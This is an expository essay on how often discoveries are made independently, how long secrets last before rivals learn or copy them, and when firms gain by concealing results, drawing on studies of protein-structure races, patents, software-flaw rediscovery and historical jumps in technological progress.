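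How hard ideas are to find also affects which secrets end up with a single holder. Suppose a field has 500 easy ideas, with an average of five finders per idea, and 500 hard ones, with an average of half a finder. About 497 of the easy ideas and 197 of the hard ones have at least one finder, but only 17 of the easy ideas have exactly one, compared with 152 of the hard ones. Hard ideas therefore make up just over a quarter of all discoveries but nine-tenths of those with a single finder.

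Searchers may make this imbalance worse by crowding into the easier problems. In *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects*, Choi examined products that need two inventions, such as a battery and its charger. A firm that patents one can demand payment from whoever invents the other. Firms therefore rush to claim the easier invention, and too few work on the harder one. Whoever solves the harder problem is then more likely to have solved it alone, though the owner of the easier patent can take a share of the proceeds.

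The bias isn't always in this direction. In Chatterjee and Evans (2004), *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure*, two firms choose in each period between two projects, only one of which can succeed, and each sees what the other has done. If the projects differ only in their chance of being the right one, the firms divide their efforts as efficiently as a single planner would. If the projects also differ in cost, the firms can duplicate each other's work too much or too little. According to Matros and Smirnov, the firms in that model can work on the expensive project too often.

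### What happened when contests gained rivals

The formulas above mostly treat each searcher's success rate as fixed. But a searcher with more rivals is less likely to win, so may not try as hard. If effort fell fast enough as the number of rivals grew, a larger group might find no more than a small one.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) measured this in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, using records from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Several hundred people entered each contest, and TopCoder divided them into groups of up to 20, called rooms. Every room had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems, and contestants competed for rank and any prize money mainly within their own room. They could see who else was in the room and how highly TopCoder rated them. A computer tested the programs, and faster solutions earned more points.

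Room sizes varied largely by chance, because entrants didn't divide evenly into twenties and some failed to turn up. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms of different sizes that were working on the same problem, while allowing for differences in skill. They had 9,661 such observations covering 645 problems. This is how scores changed with each additional contestant:

| Type of problem | Change in room's average score | Change in room's best score |
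|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| One field of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields of knowledge | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The average score was about 283 points, so each new rival lowered it by a little under 2 per cent. The best score was less affected because a larger room was more likely to contain somebody with an unusually good solution. On problems from a single field, such as simple mathematics, programmers could follow a standard method, and the discouragement from having more rivals outweighed this benefit. On problems that combined several fields, nobody knew beforehand which approach would work best, and a larger room tended to produce a better winning solution.

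Discouragement did reduce scores, but it offset only part of the effect of adding contestants. Going from 15 contestants to 20 increases their number by a third, and on these figures the total points scored in the room would rise by about 23 per cent. If points are a rough guide to success rates, weaker effort cancels less than a third of the effect of the extra people, and the lead still shrinks as more people join a race.

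Two of the problems show how difficulty affects the number of solvers. One was to find how many playing cards it takes to build a bridge out over the edge of a table. TopCoder received 264 answers, and 82 per cent were right, so a room of 18 people who submitted answers would almost never have had only one solver. The other was to calculate the chance that basketball players could work the ball into an ideal scoring position. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it. In a room of 18 such people working independently, two or three would have solved it on average, and only about one room in five would have had a sole solver.

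These conditions favoured finding the same thing, because the contestants all had the same problem, knew that it had a solution and could see how many points it was worth. Nearly all the rooms also had between 15 and 20 people, so the results are little help in judging what happens when a second searcher joins a first. They apply better to races towards a known goal than to ideas whose value nobody suspects.

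Strong and weak competitors also respond differently to more rivals. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests that assigned people to groups at random. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* (2017) gives a possible reason. With more entrants, the best rival is likely to do better, so a strong contestant has to work harder to win. The strongest rivals are also most likely to come second, so the winner of a crowded race may hold the secret alone for less time than the fall in average effort suggests.

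## How often do others make the same discovery independently?

Scientists and inventors, unlike TopCoder contestants, choose their own problems, and may seldom choose the same one. Famous cases make independent discovery look common. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell filed for a patent on the telephone a few hours before a competitor, Elisha Gray, reached the patent office. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880. Estimates of its frequency range from about 1 case in 5,000 to more than half of cases, mostly because researchers have counted different things.

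### Lists of famous cases

Ogburn and Thomas, the sociologists behind the 1922 list, counted 148 multiples, which are discoveries that two or more people make independently. The sociologist Robert Merton later collected 264 and came to think that a discovery made only once is the unusual case. He proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Part of his evidence was the work of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many discoveries unpublished, which other people made again without knowing of his work. The legal scholar Mark Lemley made a similar claim about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), that separate teams had reached almost every major invention at nearly the same time.

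According to an article in INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked Ogburn and Thomas for being vague about what makes two discoveries the same. The steam turbine illustrates the difficulty. Gustaf de Laval invented one in 1882 and Charles Parsons invented another in 1884, but they were of different types. In a technology race, whether two inventions are the same type matters less than whether buyers would accept one in place of the other. If they would, the second inventor can end the first one's monopoly without learning how the first machine works.

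Two people can also have the same idea even though only one of them can use it. When Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, it learned that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar device in 1926. Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials available then, so he was never a rival in the race to make one.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter took about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia and looked for other inventors of each. He included inventions whether or not anyone had repeated them, because lists of multiples leave out discoveries with one finder. Somebody else had at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked for 105 of the inventions (55 per cent), and had succeeded or come close for 72 (38 per cent). Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without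 knowing of one another. The rate varied little between decades, or between electrical, chemical and mechanical inventions.

The 38 per cent figure is more useful for understanding a race, but it includes some machines that never quite worked. Potter also had to judge who had copied whom. For example, he left out Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanizing rubber because Hancock seems to have started from a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. When historians called two efforts independent, Potter generally accepted their judgement.

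### Scientists beaten to publication

In 1966, Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever published their results before they could. According to Clancy, 63 per cent said it had happened at least once in their careers. A career contains many projects, however, and only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current work. Clancy doubles this to about 2.5 per cent per project, assuming the average respondent was halfway through. The scientists decided for themselves whether a rival's result was the same as theirs, and they could count only the rivals they had heard of.

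Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, leave a much better record. They upload each solved structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that keeps it confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload the same protein before either result is public, neither can have taken the answer from the other's published work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 per cent. Because every race also has a winner, a team's chance of losing one was about 3 per cent.

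Proteins suit this kind of count because each has essentially one correct structure. Two economists, by contrast, can study the minimum wage with different methods and reach different results, so neither has necessarily beaten the other. Hill and Stein treated proteins as the same if their amino acid chains were at least 50 per cent alike. They could have set a stricter threshold, but they found a similar penalty for losing when they required a complete match.

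In one race, two teams modeled a protein complex that helps the body clear toxins. A team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But Irvine uploaded its model in the spring of 2013, one week before Leiden uploaded a nearly identical one. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science*, and other researchers cited it 52 times over five years, compared with 39 times for Leiden's.

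On average, the losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winning one, or 44 per cent of the pair's total. In models of races where the first finisher takes everything, it would receive nothing. Hill and Stein found no difference in citations when the two results came out within a month of each other. When the gap was eight months, the loser's penalty was about 50 per cent, though slower teams may also have differed in other ways. When a lesser-known laboratory beat a famous one, the winner got only 46 per cent of the citations, so reputation could outweigh finishing first. Hill and Stein suggest that a second experiment may be valuable as a check on the first, which would make losing less damaging in this field than in pure mathematics.

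The biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected much worse. They put the chance that a rival would publish first, after they had finished a project, at 27 per cent, and thought the loser would get 59 per cent fewer citations. So people in a secretive field may rush to use what they know because they overestimate how many others know it.

Two other methods give figures on either side of this one. Painter and colleagues (2020), whose work Clancy also describes, looked at 3,488 technical terms that entered the literature on evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and stayed in use. For 5.6 per cent of them, more than one paper introduced the term in the same year, but some of those papers shared an author, so the true rate of independent discovery is lower. Bikard, who described his method in *Idea Twins* (2020), looked for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together inside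 the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million papers, so fewer than 1 paper in 1,000 belonged to a pair.

That number is too low to use as a rate, because Bikard counts a pair of papers only if each has at least five citations and at least three articles with available text cite them together. Hill and Stein point out that the method also misses any race in which the winner took nearly all the citations or the loser gave up. Bikard offers his pairs for comparing what happens to two versions of one discovery, and they are better suited to that.

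### Patents

Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. It issued 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides this number by roughly 6.3 million successful applications from about the same period and gets a rate of 0.02 per cent.

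But a case reaches that stage only if both inventors apply at about the same time and claim substantially the same thing. An inventor who hears that a rival is ahead may never file, or may claim only what the rival left out.

Rejected applications give a much higher figure. Patent examiners turn down an application if an earlier patent covers the invention. Of 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007, examiners used about 14 per cent as grounds for rejecting at least one application filed in the decade from 2008. Many of these rejections were not final, because an applicant can ask for a broad patent and then accept a narrower one. Clancy estimates that at most 57 per cent of the rejections stopped the application, so up to about 8 per cent of the patented inventions were reinvented within a decade.

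This is 400 times the interference rate, though both figures come from the same office. The 8 per cent may be too high because some later applicants were imitators who had read the first patent and failed to change the invention enough, or too low because other people found the patent in time and dropped projects that would have reproduced it. Nobody knows which error is larger. A change in the rules provides a small clue. When the patent office began to publish applications after 18 months, often well before granting them, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15 per cent. Most of the overlap, then, was not caused by inventors' inability to look up the earlier application.

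### Flaws in software

Software flaws are useful for studying independent discovery because some organizations keep the flaws they find secret for years and can see how often others find the same ones. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, obtained data on more than 200 flaws that a private group had found and kept secret. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), they estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of such flaws in a year.

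Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a rate about three times as high in *Taking Stock*, published the same year. They examined more than 4,300 reported flaws in widely used programs, including web browsers and the Android phone system, and counted how often a second person reported the same flaw. This happened within a year for between 15 and 20 per cent of the flaws. For Android, the share was 13.9 per cent after 60 days and 20 per cent after 90.

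Both rates can be right, because the two sets of flaws are different. A private group has little reason to keep a flaw that others will soon find, while the public reports include many easy ones. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that half of all flaws are easy, with a 30 per cent chance of a second finder each year, and half are hard, with a 5 per cent chance. The average is 17.5 per cent, but a group that keeps only the hard ones will see 5 per cent. The companies that make the programs also encourage people to look for flaws, sometimes by paying for reports, so more people are searching for the kind that become public.

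Ablon and Bogart could also count a second finder only if the flaw became public. If another group had found it and kept quiet too, the first group would not have known. Their figure of 5.7 per cent is therefore a lower limit on rediscovery. The reports that Herr and colleagues used come from people willing to tell the software's maker, so they also miss silent finders. The reports may also include some pairs of finders who followed the same public hint.

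Both studies are too old to show whether searching with AI has raised the rate. AI could raise it if many people use the same system. Suppose a system has a 30 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw each time it is run, and 20 people each run it once, independently. Anyone who finds the flaw then has only about a 1 in 900 chance of being the only one to find it. If one group has a system that nobody else can use, AI could instead lower the rate, because that group may find flaws that nobody else can.

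### Discoveries that the counts miss

Famous lists make independent discovery look too common, but counts of finished work understate it. Once a result is public, most people who were working on it stop or turn to something else, and their unfinished projects are not counted.

Counting only finished projects can greatly understate how often others make the same discovery independently, because publication can lead other teams to give up. Suppose that for 30 out of every 100 discoveries, a second team would finish within two years of the first, with every delay equally likely. If the first team publishes three months after finishing and everyone still working then gives up, only one-eighth of the second teams, or about 4, will finish. A count of finished projects would then put the rate at about 4 per cent, when the true figure was 30.

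Hill and Stein found some of these hidden races by looking for teams that had collected their data but not yet solved the structure when a rival's answer came out. Among the races with good enough records to compare, 1,778 teams had lost at this earlier stage and 979 after uploading their results. If the ratio is similar across the whole archive, about 14 per cent of projects were in a race of either kind, compared with 5 per cent for the late races alone.

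The teams that lost early took about 1.4 years longer from data to completion than the teams that lost late. They tended to add more proteins and to write more about what the protein does, so readers of the final paper might not guess that it started as the same discovery. They were also more likely to use a technique that builds on an already solved structure. A team that gave up before uploading anything left no record, so 14 per cent may be an underestimate.

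Merton went further and treated discoveries with one finder as multiples that publication had cut short. Cavendish's case supports him, since the work Cavendish kept to himself could not discourage others from pursuing the same discoveries. But we know of Cavendish's discoveries because his papers survived. Historians cannot list a secret that died with its finder and was never rediscovered, and this gap can make independent rediscovery look more common than it is. Concealment can also make it look rarer, because if one firm hides a discovery and another later publishes it, the record will show a single finder.

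Wars also show what scientists do when they cannot read each other's work. After the First World War began, scientists cited papers from the opposing side 85 per cent less often than before. Clancy reports that the titles of papers on the two sides also grew less alike with every year of serious disruption. If discoveries come when the time is right, as Merton's view suggests, the two sides should have kept doing similar work. But titles show only a paper's subject, and war gave each side its own reasons to change subjects.

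The Cold War lasted much longer. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact became easier, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on similar problems. But it is not clear that the quality of mathematics changed much after the two communities came together. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may already have crossed the border, or each side may have found them independently.

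### Do contested fields have more multiples?

Most of the evidence suggests that others do make the same discovery independently. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only what a scientist could have known before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of existing papers about it. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, an increase of 60 per cent. Teams also finished the more promising structures more than two months faster and did lower-quality work on them, so the runner-up in a crowded race may still be able to improve on the winner's work.

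Facts from before the race matter because citation counts could be misleading. Papers from races average 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for other papers, but the race itself may attract attention to a protein that few people had cared about.

In the simplest entry model, a prize ten times as large draws ten times as many searchers, so an increase of 60 per cent is smaller than expected. Some competition may be hidden, because these are late races and a promising protein probably has many early ones too. Interest in the most popular proteins is very uneven. One group of closely related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

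Patents show the same pattern. Examiners are more likely to reject later applications because of a patent if it is valuable, whether value is measured by citations, lawsuits or the owner's willingness to pay renewal fees. In Hagstrom's survey, more frequently cited scientists were also more likely to say that someone had beaten them to a discovery.

The importance of the discoveries probably also explains some, but not all, of the gap between Potter's 38 per cent and the few per cent found for ordinary papers, as Potter suspects. He counted near-successes that could be years apart, while Hill and Stein required two teams to finish within months of each other. Historians have also searched much harder for Edison's rivals than for those of little-known inventors.

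Because people pursue only discoveries whose value they can already see, Clancy expects those whose value becomes clear later to be the least likely to be made by someone else. Potter's list includes some inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, and its overall rate of independent discovery is still high. But Potter did not calculate a separate rate for these inventions, and he calls his result only weak evidence against Clancy's view.

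### How long a finder might stay alone

Clancy bases a forecast on the rate for scientific papers. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of making a discovery in any given year, the chance that nobody else makes it within 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. He thinks 10 per cent a year might be more accurate for important ideas, which would lower the 20-year chance to 12 per cent.

His yearly rate is probably too low for structural biology. The 3 per cent chance of losing a late race covers only the months between uploading a structure and publishing it. If that period lasts four months on average, a chance of 2.9 per cent becomes about 8 per cent a year. The table applies the same calculation to the other rates, assuming that each stays constant:

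| Kind of discovery | Chance of another finder in a year | Still alone after 5 years | Still alone after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patented inventions (Clancy's upper estimate) | 0.8% | 96% | 85% |
| Scientific papers | 2–3% | 86–90% | 54–67% |
| Software flaws in a private stock | 5.7% | 75% | 31% |
| Protein structures | 8% | 64% | 17% |
| Reported flaws in popular software | 15–20% | 33–44% | 1–4% |

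In every row, somebody who needs a year to use a secret would have at least an 80 per cent chance of remaining its only finder. Over five years, the chance ranges from about a third to near certainty. These figures cover only independent discovery, but a holder can also lose a secret through copying or leaks.

The long forecasts are the least reliable. Discoveries that are still secret after several years are mostly hard ones, so a constant rate will overstate the chance that someone else makes them. New tools or published results can make a hard discovery easy, and then the rate can be too low. The rates are also averages over many discoveries, most of which are not the object of a major race. Potter's sample is the closest match for the largest and most visible prizes, but it has no yearly rate for the table because he did not measure how long the first inventor was the only one with the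 invention.

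## How long can valuable knowledge be kept from rivals?

The rate of independent discovery sets only an upper limit on how long a secret lasts. If rivals have a 5 per cent chance of rediscovering something each year, its holder has a 77 per cent chance of still being the only one who knows it after five years. If there is also a 30 per cent chance each year that the secret gets out in some other way, the chance falls to 13 per cent.

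### How secrets get out

The simplest way knowledge reaches rivals is that people talk. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American steel firms that ran minimills, small plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces. At ten of them, engineers routinely traded technical know-how with other firms, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would phone somebody he had met at a conference. The other engineer would help if the information was useful but not vital to his own firm, and if the caller seemed able to return the favour. Some firms even trained a competitor's workers for free. The eleventh firm, Quanex, allowed no plant visits and traded nothing, and von Hippel had included it because others told him it behaved differently.

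One of the more open firms worked out how to roll a steel shape that no other minimill could make, and earned an extra $140 a ton from it. For comparison, ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to produce in 1981. The firm kept the method secret for several years, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

These are managers' own accounts, and know-how trading is more common in some industries than in others. In pilot interviews, von Hippel found it widespread among aerospace firms but rare or absent among makers of powdered metals. Engineers also hold back what they consider vital, so this trading may reveal little about how quickly the most valuable secrets leak.

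A firm can forbid such conversations more easily than it can keep out visitors. Suppliers come to sell and repair equipment, notice any changes to it, and then visit the firm's competitors. Customers ask for tours to check the quality of what they are buying.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know the secret. If each of ten people independently has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away in a year, it has about a 60 per cent chance of staying secret for five years. With 100 people, the chance is less than 1 per cent. Employees who change jobs are a particular risk, because they take their skills with them even if they leave every document behind.

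A rival can also learn from a product by taking it apart, which engineers call reverse engineering. Some electronics firms have sealed their circuits in epoxy resin to make this harder. A state may use spies, as the Soviet Union did to learn about the atomic bomb.

Even a product that rivals can't examine shows them that it can be made. After August 1945, for example, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible. Suppose a rival thinks a method has a 10 per cent chance of working and would be worth $100 million if it did. The rival should spend no more than $10 million on trying it. Once it sees somebody else succeed, it can justify spending nearly ten times as much, although it still doesn't know how the method works.

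### How soon rivals find out and catch up

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published figures from 100 American firms on how fast information reached their competitors. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year. But firms may not know when their rivals learned something, and a few secrets may have lasted for decades despite these averages.

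Rivals who know how a product works still need time and money to copy it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes an earlier study in which he and his colleagues measured the cost and time of legally imitating 48 new chemical, drug, electronics and machinery products. They counted everything from the imitator's first research to the day it began selling, including the cost of getting around any patent. On average, imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 per cent as long. But for about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40 per cent of the original time or more than 100 per cent.

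An innovator's lead depends on when the imitator starts. Suppose a product takes five years to develop and an average imitator needs three and a half to copy it. If the imitator starts on the day the product goes on sale, the innovator has the market to itself for three and a half years. If the imitator instead hears of the project 15 months after it begins and starts at once, it may need the full five years because it has no finished product to copy, but it will be only 15 months behind. Hiding the decision to develop a product can therefore matter more than hiding the details of the finished product.

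In the sample that Mansfield's team studied, competitors imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. Only 34 of the 48 products had been imitated when the team collected its data, and for the other 14 it relied on the innovators' estimates. Firms had also chosen to sell all of these products, and a secret that a firm uses only inside its own factory could last much longer.

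*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured the time between the first sale of each of 46 major products and the arrival of competitors. That time averaged almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century and 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. The later figure is consistent with Mansfield's, but neither directly measures how long a secret lasted. Rivals may have known how to make a product for years but lacked the money or the customers, or been waiting for a patent to expire. Each period's average also depends on only a few cases, because the 46 products are spread over a century.

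Knowledge that nobody hides can take just as long to spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to track how ideas move between firms. The most common delay before one firm cited another was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. Firms may have read the work long before they cited it, so they probably learned of it sooner than these delays suggest. Using an idea can take longer still. According to Mansfield, it generally took more than ten years for all the major American firms in coal, steel, railways and brewing to begin using important new techniques. The holder of a secret may therefore keep its edge for years after the secret is out, because its rivals are slow to use it.

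### Secrecy or a patent

A firm that fears copying can apply for a patent, but it must publish a description of the invention. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of managers of American industrial laboratories. The managers estimated the share of their firms' recent innovations that each method, such as patents, secrecy or a head start, had effectively protected. The paper analyses 1,165 of the 1,478 replies.

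In most industries, managers ranked patents last among ways to protect innovations, and secrecy and a head start first. Makers of computers, steel and cars relied mainly on a head start to protect new products. Secrecy was commonly the main protection for new manufacturing processes, which makes sense because a firm can sell a product without revealing how it makes it. The shares of innovations protected by each method added up to between 200 and 300 per cent, so many innovations had more than one kind of protection.

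The survey counted innovations without weighting them by value. Cohen and colleagues point out that a method that protects only 10 per cent of a firm's innovations might protect 90 per cent of their total value. The survey answers are also more than 30 years old.

Secrecy scored much higher than it had in a survey from the early 1980s. Some of the increase may be because Cohen and colleagues reworded the questions and replaced the scale. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, who ran the earlier survey, also noted in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (2013, a reprint of their 1987 report) that rivals can get around many patents.

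Firms in Mansfield's study estimated that patents had raised the cost of imitating their patented products by a median of only 11 per cent. Patents added more for prescription drugs, about 30 per cent, because a competitor can often work out what is in a pill quickly and cheaply. Firms thought patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 per cent. Two unpatented products would have been easier to copy if they had been patented, because the firm would have had to publish what it was hiding.

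Firms nevertheless patent most of what they can, partly to stop rivals from patenting related inventions and partly to have something to bargain with. A patent also doesn't have to reveal the whole invention. Cohen and colleagues mention chemical firms that patent some elements and keep the rest secret, so a rival that has read the patent may still lack an essential step.

Governments can impose secrecy too. During the Second World War, the United States put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, in fields such as radar and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view, but that they also held back commercial use and later inventions that might have built on it. His study is good evidence that a state can hide thousands of inventions for a few years,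 but weaker evidence about peacetime, when inventors are less willing to keep quiet and can't expect the orders to be lifted at the end of a war.

### Skill that documents do not carry

Rivals cannot get some kinds of knowledge from documents alone. A person can read everything written about riding a bicycle and still be unable to ride one. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge, because the people who have it cannot fully put it into words.

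In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had recently made public. He found that no laboratory had succeeded using only written instructions. Those that succeeded had all dealt with people who already had a working laser. Written instructions can be insufficient even when nobody is hiding anything, because a builder may copy the right length of wire from a colleague's machine without either of them realizing that the length matters.

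Tacit knowledge may also explain one of Mansfield's odder results. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, even though the copies were no better. In many of these cases, the innovator knew more about the field from long experience of developing and making similar products, and its patents contained none of that knowledge.

In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons designers rely on tacit knowledge, the judgement they acquire from experienced colleagues and from tests. If everyone stopped designing bombs, the world might therefore partly lose the ability to make them. One piece of evidence is that Soviet physicists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945 but did not test their own until 1949. Tacit knowledge can explain only part of that delay, because they also had to find uranium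 and build reactors. A later generation relearning bomb design would also already know that a bomb can work.

Tacit knowledge protects a lead best when few people have it and they stay with their employer. Rivals can easily get it by hiring those people, though it is hard to get from stolen documents. The steel minimills that trained their competitors' workers gave away know-how that no patent or blueprint could have conveyed.

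### When it pays to conceal a partial result

A firm often has to decide about secrecy before it has a finished product. Once it has solved the first part of a problem, it can announce the result and collect any reward for doing so, or say nothing and work on the rest alone. Song and Zhao model a two-stage race in which a firm announces an early success but hides a later one, and they derive the date after which no firm will announce anything.

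Two firms are working on a first stage that may be impossible. The first firm to announce a solution collects a reward F, but its rival can then use the solution too, and the two have equal chances of winning the final reward P. Announcing is therefore worth F + P/2.

If the firm says nothing, it will collect both rewards unless its rival catches up by solving the first stage too. It is safe if it finishes the second stage before that happens, or if the rival gives up. If the rival does catch up, the two are level, and each can expect half of everything. With a chance q that the rival catches up, silence is worth (F + P)(1 − q/2). Silence is therefore better when

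q < P ÷ (F + P).

In other words, the firm should hide its success if the chance that its rival catches up is smaller than the final reward's share of the total. The chance depends on how much longer the rival will keep trying. If a firm's success rate is h in the first stage and s in the second, and the rival will give up after a further time T, then

q = h ÷ (h + s) × (1 − e^(−(h+s)T)).

Early in the race, T is long and q is high, so the firm announces a first-stage success. As the time for giving up approaches, q falls towards zero, and at some point staying silent becomes better. From then on, neither firm announces a first-stage success, and neither can learn from the other's work.

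The first row below is Song and Zhao's worked example if we measure time in years and set F at $10 million. The first stage has an 80 per cent chance of being possible, h is 1 and s is 0.5, and each firm spends $2 million a year until it solves the first stage. For the other rows, we applied the same equations to larger final rewards. The last column is the chance that the rival catches up with a firm that succeeds just as concealment begins.

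| Final reward | Firms announce a success until | Firms give up after | Chance that the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Month 16 | Month 18 | 17% |
| $5 million | Month 15 | Month 21 | 33% |
| $10 million | Month 13 | Month 24 | 50% |
| $15 million | Month 9 | Month 27 | 60% |

A larger final reward makes firms hide their results sooner and lengthens the period of concealment from about two months to about 18. If the final reward reached $20 million, a firm would hide a success no matter when it came. But the larger reward also keeps the rival searching nine months longer, so a firm that hides its result to win that reward is more likely to find that its rival has the same result.

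The model understates the risk of concealment because it assumes exactly two firms and no leaks. A larger prize would probably attract more firms. And if rivals usually learn how something works within a year, as Mansfield found, a firm cannot count on keeping its result secret for 18 months, and may do better to announce it while it can still collect the first reward.

### Do larger prizes lead firms to hide more?

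*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms racing to develop a product, where the first to finish wins the whole prize. Each firm can use an old, slow method or look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster method can patent it and license it to its rival, or keep it secret.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the product takes ten years on average with the old method and two with the new one, but finding the new method takes five. Each firm spends $10 million a year. One firm finds the new method while its rival is still looking.

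1. If the firm patents the method, its rival can refuse a licence and go back to the old method, which would give it a one in six chance of winning. The firm can charge a fee that leaves the rival no better off than that.
2. If the firm says nothing, its rival keeps looking for a method that the firm already has. The rival's chance of winning is then only one in seven.
3. Secrecy therefore adds 1/42 of the prize to the firm's expected winnings. But a licence would make the race shorter, and the saving in research costs is worth about $14 million to the firm.

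Secrecy is the better choice when the prize is above about $580 million, the point at which 1/42 of the prize exceeds $14 million. With a prize of $500 million, patenting is worth about $413 million to the firm and secrecy about $411 million. With a prize of $1 billion, secrecy is worth $840 million and patenting $830 million.

So a larger prize can lead firms to hide more, but in this example secrecy is worth at most about 3 per cent more than a licence, however large the prize. A modest risk of a leak would cancel that advantage.

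The result also assumes that the law gives the first firm a prior-use defence, which lets it keep using its method if the rival later finds and patents it, because the firm had it already. If the defence worked in no more than three-quarters of cases, the firm in the example would do better to patent its method, however large the prize. Kim and Poggi conclude that firms will conceal their discoveries when the prize is very large and the defence is very reliable, and that the product may then take longer to appear than with a smaller prize. They suggest testing this by comparing industries where prior use is easy to prove with those where it is hard.

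Being able to conceal an advance does not always slow progress. In Curello's model of a shared technology, people work harder when they can privately discard small improvements.

Concealment also changes what rivals try. When everyone can see the best existing design, most people improve it in small steps. In the model in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), people who cannot see it must either refine their own, usually inferior, designs or attempt a larger leap past a leader whose position they do not know. Records are then broken less often, which helps the holder of the best design stay ahead. But large leaps make up a larger share of the progress that still occurs, and a rival whose leap succeeds may overtake the holder without learning its secret.

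## Has hidden knowledge decided technology races in the past?

If secrets often decided races, the history of technology should contain many sudden jumps, because an actor with an important secret would produce something far better than its rivals expected. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) is the broadest search for such jumps. Jumps can have other causes, such as a sudden rise in spending, so the survey can show how often they happened but not whether secrets caused them.

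### Measuring jumps in years

AI Impacts collected suggestions of sudden progress from its staff, online searches and the public. It then looked for historical figures on each, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and worked out how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record came. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, a machine that reaches 800 today has made 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years early. AI Impacts counted anything at least 10 years early as a jump and anything at least 100 years early as a large one. It also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

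Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump, but the data for many of these were sparse or erratic. Ten events produced large, clear jumps in 12 of the trends (32 per cent). The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead in the speed of sending a short message, although it took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month.

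The size of a jump, measured in years of progress, depends on how one extends the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If ships had been growing at a steady percentage rate, it was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the growth of warships had been speeding up, and a curve that accounts for this puts the *Great Eastern* only 11 or 13 years ahead.

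Jumps were also more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. A builder can greatly improve one feature by sacrificing the rest. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was an exceptionally large ship, but its owners ran it at a loss for years. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction. This supports Christiano's view that jumps are rarer in the things people pay for.

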